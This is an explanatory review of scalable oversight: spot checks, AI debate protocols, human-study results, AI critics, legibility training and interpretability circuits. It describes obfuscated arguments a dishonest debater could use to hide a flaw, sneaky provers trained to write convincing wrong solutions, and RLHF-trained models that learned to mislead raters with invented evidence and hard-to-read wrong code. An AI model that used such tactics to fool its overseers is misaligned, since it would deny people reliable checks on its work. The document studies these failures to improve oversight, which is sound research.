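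The figure of 113 steps is the least reliable. It extrapolates Lim and colleagues' result for plain chains of thought from about four steps to more than a hundred, and the next best format in that experiment would allow only 53.

All the extrapolated figures would be about ten times higher if one step in a thousand were wrong and the detection rates stayed the same. That error rate may be a fairer assumption for code that has already passed automated tests, but people would probably detect a smaller share of errors that rare.

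## Can a person check a long argument by examining only part of it?

An overseer who can reliably check only a dozen steps might still be able to judge a thousand-step argument if she checks the right dozen. She could choose steps at random, or have two AI systems argue about where the mistake is. How well either method works depends largely on how many errors it takes to make the conclusion wrong.

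### Random spot checks

Suppose that a fraction f of the steps in a long argument is bad, and that an overseer checks k steps chosen at random. If she recognises every bad step she looks at, the chance that she misses them all is

> (1 − f)ᵏ

If 5 per cent of an argument's steps are bad, a person who checks 59 steps at random has just under a 5 per cent chance of finding no bad steps, assuming she recognises every bad step she looks at. That number of checks is enough whether the argument has a thousand steps or a million. If she recognises only 60 per cent of the bad steps she looks at, she needs 99 checks to bring the chance below 5 per cent.

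A single bad step can ruin an argument of 1,000 steps. If there is only one, an overseer who checks 59 steps at random, without error, has only a 5.9 per cent chance of finding it. She would have to check 950 steps to have a 95 per cent chance. If she recognises only 60 per cent of bad steps, her chance is at most 60 per cent even if she reads the whole argument.

Random checks stop an attacker from hiding an error where the overseer never looks, but the attacker can still choose a kind of error that she won't recognise.

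Spot checks suit conclusions that would survive a few errors. In an example adapted from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), an AI system claims that most of the 99 papers on a topic support some assumption, and lists 66 as supporting it. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so at least 17 of the 66 must be wrongly listed. An overseer who checked ten of the 66 at random would then have at least a 96 per cent chance of finding an error. If the system lists only 50 papers, a single wrong entry could reverse the majority, and the overseer would have to check 48 of the 50 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

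Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, call a computation robust if a small share of wrong answers can't change its result. They argue that a result based on human judgements ought to be robust anyway, because people make mistakes. Designers can often make a computation more robust by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer, although a majority won't help if most people make the same mistake. Their method needs only one AI system, which sends short numerical summaries of its answers before it learns which ones the overseer will check, so that it can't adjust its answers to suit the questions.

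*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) develops a similar method for practical use and tests it on a program that looks at many random fragments of an image and takes a majority vote on whether they show a particular digit. Votes like this are often robust, unlike most code changes, which one wrong line can break.

### How a debate narrows a dispute

An overseer could have a second AI system look for the error instead of searching at random. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose a game in which two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which system made the most useful true statements. Only one system can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Developers would use the person's verdicts to train both systems.

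One example involves counting prime numbers. Suppose one system, the defender, claims there are 169 primes below 1,000. There are really 168, and the other system, the challenger, disputes the claim. The defender must split the range in half and give a count for each half. The judge checks that the two counts add up to 169. If they do, at least one must be wrong, and the challenger says which. The defender then splits that half, and so on.

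| Range in dispute | Defender's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 999 | 169 | 168 |
| 500 to 999 | 74 | 73 |
| 750 to 999 | 37 | 36 |
| 875 to 999 | 19 | 18 |
| 989 only, after six more splits | 1 | 0 |

The judge never sees the last column. She does nine additions, one for each split, and then checks whether 989 is prime, which it isn't, because it equals 23 × 43. A single random check would have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding that number. With a million numbers instead of a thousand, the debate would need only about ten more splits.

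The method works because the challenger knows at every split which half contains the error. Irving and colleagues base their proposal on a broader version of this assumption, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that only experiments can show where it holds.

They also prove a result about what debate could achieve in principle. A judge who can only check a finished solution can handle problems like a sudoku, where checking is easy even if solving is hard. With one statement from each side, the defender can win if

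> ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

In words, there is some statement x about the question q such that, whatever reply y the challenger gives, the judge H says yes. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, perfect play answers every question in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if this takes an astronomical amount of time. One example is working out who would win a game of Go with a limited number of turns if both players played perfectly.

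The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes, and Irving and colleagues call it an analogy. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumptions and calculates how little the judge has to read. The defender writes down the result of every step in a computation made of m simple logical operations, and the challenger points to one step. The judge reads that step's number, its result and its two inputs, a total of log₂(m) + 3 bits (yes-or-no values). For a million steps, that is about 23 bits.

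The judge in this proof reads just twenty-three bits and only has to apply a rule such as "both inputs must be true". Real disputes, though, may end on a step that is short but hard to understand. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long. The debate narrows to an inference about "forgetful functors", a term the judge has never seen. She may be able to confirm that the inference follows from statements both sides accept, but she would not notice if the proof had defined the term wrongly, as the Lean proof about odd perfect numbers did with "perfect".

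Irving and colleagues tested a small version of debate with a computer program as the judge. The program had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels, and it was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9 per cent of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the judge in the debate only had to choose between two digits. When it had to choose among all ten in a debate, it was right 74.4 per cent of the time.

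Debate mainly helps a human judge locate errors. Take the earlier checker who examines 80 per cent of steps and recognises 75 per cent of the errors in them. If one step in a hundred is wrong, a third of hundred-step explanations will still contain an error after she checks them. A challenger that always pointed her to a bad step would cut this to about 16 per cent, if she still recognised only 75 per cent of the errors. She might recognise more once she knew where to look, but a persuasive challenger could also talk her into rejecting a sound step.

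### What doubly-efficient debate assumes

Irving and colleagues' theorem holds even if an honest debater can win only by trying every possible solution, which no real system could do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) removes this weakness. In its protocols, if a problem takes T steps to solve, the honest side can win with effort that grows only slightly faster than T, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with T.

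In the simplest version, the defender writes out all its working, the challenger points to one step, and a person judges that step. Another version allows for disagreement among people. Suppose the defender is an AI system reviewing studies on caffeine and learning, and it excludes one because of a clear flaw. It must predict what share of people would agree that the study has that flaw, say three quarters. If the challenger objects, the organisers ask people, and the defender wins if the share who agree is close enough to its prediction.

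The number of human judgements needed in this version doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be large. It depends on how sensitive the final answer is to small changes in people's judgements. If a one-point shift in the percentage of people who say yes to each question can shift the probability of the final answer by at most K percentage points, the number of judgements grows with K². K is low for a question about average opinion, but for a question about whether an odd number of people would say yes, it is so high that the protocol saves no work. Even when K is 1, the constants in the published protocol imply about 20 million judgements of a single disputed step, because the protocol estimates the share of people who say yes very precisely. The researchers presumably chose the constants to keep the proof simple, and a practical version could work with less certainty.

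The protocol also requires the AI system to write out an argument that people could check in full if they had enough time. This rules out answers the system can reach only by reasoning that people couldn't follow however much time they had.

The proof also treats people's judgements as the standard of correctness, which is a problem when those judgements are wrong. Suppose a disputed line of code protects passwords with MD5, and most of the people asked don't know that MD5 is weak. The defender can win by correctly predicting that they will accept the line. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when people answer some of the questions incorrectly.

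### Errors that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates in which people argued about physics problems. They had changed the rules to stop dishonest debaters from winning through evasion or ambiguous wording, but they couldn't stop one tactic, which they call an obfuscated argument. A debater could construct an argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could say which step was at fault.

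They illustrate it with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors is far harder. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above X, and concludes that it has no prime factors. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't tell which without finding a factor.

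Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to fool a judge, since she could learn to distrust arguments that rely on finding factors. But they give a general recipe. To defend a false claim F, pick another claim A that is about as likely to be true as false. Then assert two things:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these two assertions is false, but nobody who is unsure about A can say which. The debater can defend each of them in the same way with a new uncertain claim, making four assertions, again with exactly one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024. The honest debater can say only that each has about a one in a thousand chance of being false, and a judge who checks one at random has the same chance of finding the flaw.

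A sound argument of 1,024 steps would look almost the same to the judge as a flawed one. In either case, one side would say it had no errors, the other would say it had one somewhere, and nearly every step she checked would be correct. Honest arguments in the physics debates were often long too, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident about a single step to side with the honest debater.

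Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust a debate only when a random search would have found a flaw, either because the argument is short enough or because it would take many flaws to overturn it. That seems right when the defender builds its argument to hide the flaw, or when training has rewarded it for doing so. But their conclusion is too pessimistic about ordinary mistakes, which a capable challenger can often find.

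### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by changing the second system's task. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true, rather than having to find the false one. The prover then picks one and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen claim until they reach a question that a person can judge. The prover earns points for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, and more points when the errors are bigger.

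Suppose a prover's argument depends on four claims all being true. The prover and the estimator can both determine that one claim is false, but neither can identify which. The estimator gives each claim a 75 per cent chance of being true, and no chance that all four are. The prover could gain much only if it could identify the false claim, so an error that neither system can find counts against the prover.

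This also penalises some correct arguments, because an estimator can give low probabilities to many claims when there is nothing wrong with them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win if it knows the answers to all its smaller claims and its argument is stable. They leave open whether another protocol could do without stability. If each smaller claim has at most a chance ε of changing from its true answer, the chance that the conclusion changes must be no more than

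> ρ × ε

where ρ measures how fragile the argument is. When 66 of 99 papers support a claim, ρ is about 4. When only 50 do, it is 50. If the conclusion needs every one of n steps, ρ is n. Stability is thus closely related to the property that makes random spot checks work.

Most mathematical proofs are fragile in this sense. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and save this kind of debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. When an honest prover has only a fragile argument, the protocol tends to reject it, so fragility mainly raises the false-alarm rate. The guarantee against false arguments doesn't require stability.

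Li and colleagues have since designed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The defender again splits its claim into smaller ones. If the challenger shows that the argument is too fragile, the defender loses at once. Otherwise the challenger picks one of the smaller claims at random, favoring those that matter more to the conclusion. If the original claim is false, the challenger has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false smaller claim.

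Suppose an argument has three levels, with 99 claims supporting each claim above them, which makes 970,299 claims at the bottom. If ρ is 4 at every level and the conclusion is false, each run of the debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of ending on a false claim, so 191 runs would expose the false conclusion at least 95 per cent of the time. A person would make 191 judgements instead of nearly a million. If every claim had to be true, ρ would be 99 and each run might have only a 1 in 970,299 chance. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it uses only people's judgements and no information about how they reach them.

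Their protocol improves on the 2025 guarantee, which holds only on average over many questions. The 2025 proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. Its procedure for constructing one requires the correct answers, so nobody could run it. The prover also can't split a claim into many parts at once, because the bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ for q parts, which is about a billion for ten parts.

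Nobody has proved that ordinary training would produce debaters that play these games well. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that this question should be central to research on scalable oversight. The theory is also still changing. An early version of the prover-estimator paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and corrected it.

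### Oversight as a question of cost

Some researchers think that work on scalable oversight pays too much attention to AI actions that nobody could understand. They think people could, with enough time, judge almost any single action by the AI systems that matter most in the near future. But there are too many actions to judge each one this way, so they think the aim should be to get better checking from each hour of human time.

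Suppose AI agents make 10,000 code changes a day and an organisation has 100 hours a day to review them. Reviewers would have 36 seconds for each change. If a second AI system disputed one change in ten and pointed to the problem, reviewers who examined only the disputed changes would have six minutes for each.

The reviewers would then never see the other 9,000 changes. The second system may miss some of the bad ones, just as eight AI models all missed the same 23 security flaws. Reviewers could set aside ten hours each day to examine 20 randomly chosen undisputed changes, spending half an hour on each. If 5 per cent of the undisputed changes were bad, and half an hour was enough to recognise a bad one, they would find at least one on 64 per cent of days. But if only one of the 9,000 was bad, they would have a 0.2 per cent chance of picking it. Random checks can show that the second system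 often misses problems, but they are unlikely to catch a rare change that would cause a disaster.

The speed of checking also matters, because an agent may have to wait for approval before it continues, and late feedback is less useful for training.

Considering the effort of checking helps with decisions like these, but it doesn't remove the limits on debate. A person might need only a minute to check any one step of an obfuscated argument, but she would still have to check nearly all of the steps to be reasonably sure of finding its single flaw.

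### Problems that don't split into small parts

Debate can help reveal some errors that don't lie in any single step. A challenger can put the bank's two conflicting definitions of income side by side. The challenger can also name a rule the explanation omitted, such as that the bank refuses everyone in one postal district, so that the overseer can test it. Randomly checking individual statements would probably reveal neither problem.

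A debate is less useful when the judge has to consider many things together. If the defender splits a five-way interaction into 31 subtractions, a challenger can point to a wrong one, and the judge can check it easily. But the question of whether those were the right subtractions might not break down into easy parts. Irving and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with evidence. They say focusing on one consideration works well if the judge can simply add the considerations up, but they are unsure whether it works when the considerations combine in more complicated ways.

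Some knowledge may not rest on an argument that can be checked step by step. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can be justifiably 90 per cent confident in many conclusions that they couldn't prove to a layperson with the same confidence. Their confidence may come from experience with thousands of similar cases. If an AI system knows something in this way, as it may, an honest debater would have no small step for the judge to check. The judge could still use the system's record on similar questions with known answers to decide whether to trust it, but she wouldn't have checked its argument.

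## Do AI assistants make people better at checking?

Proofs about debate assume judges who never make mistakes, so only experiments can show whether AI help makes real people better at checking. Researchers have tried giving people a chatbot to question, two AI systems that argue against each other, a critic that lists possible faults, and solutions written to be easy to follow. Most of the experiments report accuracy, the share of questions people got right, which can be high even when people catch few of the errors.

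### Questioning an unreliable model

In 2022 Bowman and colleagues gave people multiple-choice questions. Some came from exams in specialist subjects, and others were about short stories of 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to read. Participants could chat with a language model that often made mistakes.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Short stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
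| The model alone, best result | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts, or people with no time limit (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The participants learned to trust the model's facts more than its arithmetic. They asked about each option separately and for quotations they could look up in the story. But each result comes from only four people, because Bowman and colleagues left out one participant per task who had done far better than the others when working alone. Participants also found out the right answer after every question, which overseers usually don't.

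Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed these conversations in *Confirmation bias* and found that people who sent more than one message about an exam question were less likely to get it right. They suspect that people mostly answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answers to the rest. A rough calculation supports this. Someone who knows 43 per cent of the answers and guesses among four options for the rest will score about 57 per cent, which is what people scored without the model. If she copies the model instead of guessing, and it is right 57 per cent of the time, as it was when asked directly, she will score about 75 per cent without checking anything.

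The close match is partly luck, since the model probably did worse on questions people found hard. But if the explanation is broadly right, the benefit will shrink as models' knowledge comes to include everything their users know. The explanation doesn't account for the results for the stories, where people could check quotations against the text.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Few participants knew much about any of these. In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's first answer was wrong on exactly one of the four. Participants scored about 55 per cent before chatting with the model and 71 per cent afterwards, but the model alone scored 75 per cent.

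Half of these participants had first read AI-written arguments for both answers. This made no significant difference to their overall accuracy. In an unplanned analysis, they did better than the others on the questions the model got wrong.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They saw an AI system's answer and argument, then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. Half of them also received an AI-written list of points to look up. The group with the list scored 73 per cent and the group without it scored 74 per cent, while copying the AI system's answers would have scored 75 per cent. Experts judged only about 40 per cent of the suggested points likely to be useful.

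Ten other people did the same research with no AI help and averaged 73 per cent. Two of them scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than any of the 106, and another two scored 50 and 58 per cent. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but an organisation might gain more by choosing its overseers carefully than by giving them this kind of AI help.

The research also made participants more confident in the AI system's answers, even wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. An argument for a wrong answer may contain nine true statements and one false one. A reader who checks five of them at random has an even chance of finding only true ones, and may then feel that she has confirmed the answer.

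These results fit a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues. Across 106 experiments, people working with AI did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Working together tended to help when the people were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better.

### When accepting the advice is the better bet

Over-reliance means accepting an AI system's wrong answers. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that it isn't always careless, because people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld similarly argued that an explanation helps people decide well only if it makes the answer easier to verify. A route drawn through a maze does this because anyone can see whether the line crosses a wall, but a legal argument often doesn't, because checking it can take as long as researching the question from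 scratch.

The first experiment by Recchia and colleagues shows how checking can lower accuracy. The model's first answer was wrong in 192 cases, and participants ended with the right answer in 72 of them (38 per cent), though in 20 of those 72 the model itself had switched to the right answer during the chat. The overall score implies that participants also rejected about 18 per cent of the model's right answers. A rejection therefore roughly doubled the odds that the model was wrong.

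A person choosing between two answers gains on average from overruling the AI only if that multiplier is larger than the odds that the AI is right. Here those odds were 3 to 1, so participants would have scored higher by accepting all of the AI's answers. With a system that is right 95 per cent of the time, the multiplier would have to be above 19.

So the more reliable a system becomes, the more sense it makes for someone who wants to be right to stop checking it. An overseer, however, can send a doubtful answer for closer inspection instead of overruling it. Accepting one dangerous error may do far more harm than delaying several sound answers, so a multiplier of two may be worth having. But an organisation that rewards overseers only for how often they are right gives them an incentive to accept every answer.

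Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, most of them very experienced programmers, about how they supervise AI agents that write code. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Because AI-written code was hard to review, some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. Twelve of the 17 worked at one large company, so the findings may not hold at other workplaces.

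### Two advisers who disagree

In a debate, a second AI system does much of the checking for the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that judges' accuracy did not improve in the first experiments with short debates.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues got a much better result in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Judges had to choose between two answers to a question about a science fiction story that they couldn't read. Two copies of a language model with access to the story argued for opposite answers. In the comparison condition, consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Human judges chose the right answer 60 per cent of the time with no help, 78 per cent with consultancy and 88 per cent with debate. Letting judges question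 the debaters did not make the judges more accurate.

Software marked each quotation that matched the story exactly, and judges were told to trust only those. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without these marks a dishonest debater could have made up a different story. Most of the judges' remaining mistakes came from weak arguments for the right answer, usually because the debater had chosen poor quotations. The experiment therefore tested debates that a few lines of text could settle, where judges could rely on those lines being real.

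Later experiments used real-world questions on which people already had opinions. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people who accepted mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, in 448 sessions with an AI debate and 448 with a single AI adviser. They could question the AI systems, which cited sources.

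Accuracy rose from 63 to 70 per cent with a debate, but went from 61 to 60 per cent with one adviser. Debate's advantage was largest among people with mainstream views, who changed a right answer to a wrong one in 23 per cent of sessions with one adviser and 9 per cent of sessions with a debate. Sceptics improved with both kinds of help, and the difference between the two could be due to chance.

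Carro and colleagues asked 507 people to judge one question each about little-known developments in science and technology, such as "mirror life". Accuracy rose from 41 to 58 per cent after a debate with Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters, but fell slightly, from 51 to 49 per cent, after a session with one adviser.

The 16-point rise is less impressive than it looks because the people who read debates happened to start well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Answering at random afterwards would have raised their score by nine points. The percentages fit a group of about 90 people, and in a group that size 58 per cent is not clearly better than guessing. But when Carro and colleagues added people who had read a debate before discussing it with others, the combined score was 61 per cent, which is unlikely to be luck.

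Group discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63 per cent before it and 62 per cent after. Combining separate votes, with more weight for confident judges, gave 65 per cent. Results were similar for the spreadsheet inspectors who only pooled what they had already found alone. With the same kind of debate among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 per cent.

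People did best with debates when they could verify the evidence, which suggests that access to evidence matters at least as much as having two sides. But the three experiments differed in their questions, judges and AI systems, so the scores alone are not enough to establish this.

Recchia and colleagues raise a different objection, that consultancy is too easy to beat. Researchers tell the adviser which answer to defend, so it is wrong half the time, whereas an ordinary AI system defends the answer it chose. As of 2025, they knew of no published experiment in which an oversight method helped human judges do better than they did with a leading model that chose its own answer.

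### AI critics of code

A critic lists possible faults in an answer for a person to examine, rather than arguing for the answer. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a critic trained by OpenAI. Contractors planted subtle bugs in ChatGPT-written code and described each bug. They then rated AI-written reviews of the code, and OpenAI trained the critic to write reviews that would get high ratings.

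The critic caught substantially more planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves, even though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. The test was also somewhat biased against the AI, because OpenAI asked the contractors to plant bugs that an AI critic missed in at least one of three attempts. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they didn't know some of the Python libraries.

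The critic also reported many bugs that didn't exist. The more problems a review listed, the more likely it was to include both a real bug and an imaginary one. When contractors edited the critic's reviews, they caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, so they would seldom have found bugs the critic missed.

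OpenAI also ran a version of the critic on ChatGPT answers that one reviewer had rated flawless, most of which contained no code. People who read the critic's reports agreed that 24 per cent of the answers it flagged deserved a substantially lower rating. Without the critic, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to 6 per cent of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the first covers only answers the critic had flagged.

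McAleese and colleagues used short pieces of code and did not test bugs spread over many lines or several files. The newer AI reviewers in Yang and colleagues' study often missed such bugs, and a person who mostly edits an AI review would probably miss them too.

### Solutions written to be checked

Developers can also train the model itself to write answers that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) began by rewarding a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems. Its answers improved, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became mostly unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

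The researchers then trained two models against each other, in repeated rounds:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A much larger model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns rewards for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
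3. A new verifier trains on a mixture that includes these solutions, and the next round begins.

By the end, people could judge the helpful solutions about as well as those of the original model. The new model solved more problems than the original but fewer than the model trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax" and suggest that developers could avoid it by letting a model reason in whatever way works best and then write a separate proof for the checker.

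Solutions written for a small AI system to check were also easier for people to check. This is encouraging because developers could then train for checkability without paying people to judge every solution. Unfortunately, as training went on, people also caught fewer of the deceptive solutions, whose flaws became more subtle. One, for example, translated the words of the problem into the wrong equation. This result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues say may have had design flaws.

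The method also relied on problems with known answers, and developers won't have those answers for the questions where they most need help. Nor is it designed to make solutions faithful, since a clear and correct solution may not be the one the model used to reach its answer.

### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

Developers often train language models on human approval. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce answers that score well. If raters miss certain errors, this training can reward the model for making them.

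*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens without anyone intending it. Thirty-five people judged answers to reading questions. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the text. Another ten people, all students with programming experience, judged programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it. The table shows how often the judges accepted wrong answers and programs from the same model before and after training.

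| Task and source of the reward | Wrong work accepted before training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41% | 65% |
| Reading questions, public ratings of chatbots | 47% | 70% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 30% | 48% |

The training barely improved the model's answers, but people approved them more often. People judging programs put slightly more effort into the trained model's work, so laziness doesn't explain the higher approval rate. The model learned to support wrong answers with better-chosen or invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Its wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote.

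When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for being correct rather than for winning people's approval, its wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem was therefore the reward for approval, not training itself. Both models were small by current standards and the judges had little time, so the size of the effect may not carry over to newer systems or to experts with more time.

Khan and colleagues found a related effect with AI judges. When they selected a single adviser's most persuasive arguments, the judge became less accurate. When they did the same for both sides of a debate, the judge became more accurate, because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more. Later work trained debaters rather than only selecting their arguments. Carro and colleagues describe two such studies from 2026, both using AI feedback instead of human ratings. In one, Wells and colleagues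 improved a model's mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the other, Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less of this exploitation than standard training on AI feedback.

### When the overseer is also an AI system

If people can't keep up, weaker AI systems might supervise stronger ones. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models this as a game between an overseer and the system it oversees, and gives each player an Elo rating, the kind of score used in chess. The chance that the overseer wins is

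> 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

where the gap is the other player's rating minus the overseer's. With equal ratings the chance is 50 per cent, and with a gap of 400 points it is about 9 per cent.

In the model, each player has one rating for general ability and another for the particular game. The game rating rises in a straight line with general ability but is flat at both ends, where a player is either too weak to play at all or already as good as the game allows. A large difference in general ability can therefore produce a small difference in game rating, or the reverse.

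The researchers fitted the model to four games played by AI systems, then used it to study chains of oversight. A trusted system checks a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted checker of a stronger one still. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* gives these chances of success:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
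| Mafia, a party game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The chances are even lower with larger gaps. Debate did best because more capable debaters were no better at winning with the wrong answer, while more capable judges did improve. Less encouragingly, Recchia and colleagues suggest that the more capable judges may simply have known more of the answers, since the questions stayed equally hard throughout.

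All the overseers were AI systems, so the percentages don't apply to people. If the pattern for debate carried over to people, stronger debaters would not overwhelm a human judge, but an organisation couldn't improve its human judges by switching to a newer model, as it could with AI judges.

### Better detection or only more confidence?

Two of the experiments include enough detail to separate the detection rate from the false-alarm rate. In a debate, the judge doesn't know which side defends the answer under review. If that answer is equally likely to be correct or incorrect, a judge who picks the correct side 70 per cent of the time will reject 70 per cent of incorrect answers and 30 per cent of correct ones.

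| Kind of help | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Chat with a model (Recchia and colleagues) | 38% | 18% |
| One adviser on COVID-19 claims (Rahman and colleagues) | 37% | 16% |
| A debate on the same claims | 70% | 30% |

The first two rows are strikingly similar, although the experiments used different questions, people and AI systems. In both, people who heard from one AI system rejected fewer than four in ten of its wrong answers, which is worse than tossing a coin would have done. (A coin would also have rejected half of the right ones.)

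Debate nearly doubled the rates at which judges rejected both wrong and right answers, so a rejection still multiplied the odds of an error by 2.3, as it did with one adviser. But accepting an answer divided those odds by 2.3 after a debate, compared with only 1.3 after hearing one adviser. Debate did more than make judges more suspicious. If the judges with one adviser had merely stopped leaning towards acceptance, the usual model of signal detection suggests that they would have scored about 63 per cent, compared with 70 per cent after a debate.

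CriticGPT also raised detection but led to more false alarms, some of which people then removed. Reading arguments for both answers seems to have helped on the questions the model got wrong, though only in an unplanned analysis. Online research in the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues is the clearest case of confidence rising without better detection. People grew surer of wrong answers and did no better than if they had copied the AI system. A single adviser had a similar effect in the study by Rahman and colleagues. People with mainstream views who began and ended with the wrong answer became more confident, and the increase was twice as large with one adviser as with a debate.

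Rahman and colleagues also measured how well judges' confidence matched their accuracy, using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome. Lower is better, and someone who always answers "50 per cent" scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after a debate, slightly better than that baseline, and 0.335 after hearing one adviser, which is worse.

In the chat experiment by Bowman and colleagues, participants became both more accurate and more confident. On exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54 to 80 per cent and overtook their accuracy, which rose from 57 to 75 per cent. When their combined vote had the highest possible confidence, 99 per cent, it was right only 81 per cent of the time.

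An organisation could still use judges' confidence to decide which judgements need another look. When Khan and colleagues kept only the judgements that judges made with at least 75 per cent confidence after reading a debate, they kept 65 per cent of the questions and accuracy rose to 94 per cent. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, where judges had no verified quotations, a stricter cut-off of 85 per cent kept only 28 per cent of the judgements, and a quarter of those were wrong.

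## Can a safety argument rest on an explanation of a network's internals?

AI critics and debaters help an overseer judge what a model has written, but a safety case could instead rest on evidence about what happens inside the model. Such evidence would be valuable if the model had learned to write misleading answers. It might be a circuit, a part of a neural network that researchers have identified as performing a particular computation. Some published circuits are small enough for one person to read, but they explain very simple behaviour, and nobody seems to have measured how well people find errors in them.

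### How researchers find and test a circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes unfinished sentences about two people. One example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. The model gives the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3 per cent of such sentences.

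The model has 144 attention heads, components that move information from one word's position to another's. To find the heads that matter, Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output with what it produces for a similar sentence about three unrelated people. They counted the head as important if this greatly changed the model's preference for the right name. They started with the heads that affect the answer directly and worked backwards to the earlier heads those depend on. They also examined which words each head draws on and gave it a role. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer later heads away from John, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

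The finished circuit has 26 heads. To test it, the researchers fixed every other head at its average output, so it could no longer carry information about the names. The circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's preference for the right name. Researchers often call this share the circuit's faithfulness. The measure compares only outputs, so it tests only indirectly whether the explanation matches the computation.

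The explanation also predicted a weakness. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, a second mention of Mary should cause errors. Adding "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7 to 23 per cent, while an extra mention of John made no such difference. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing about the circuit.

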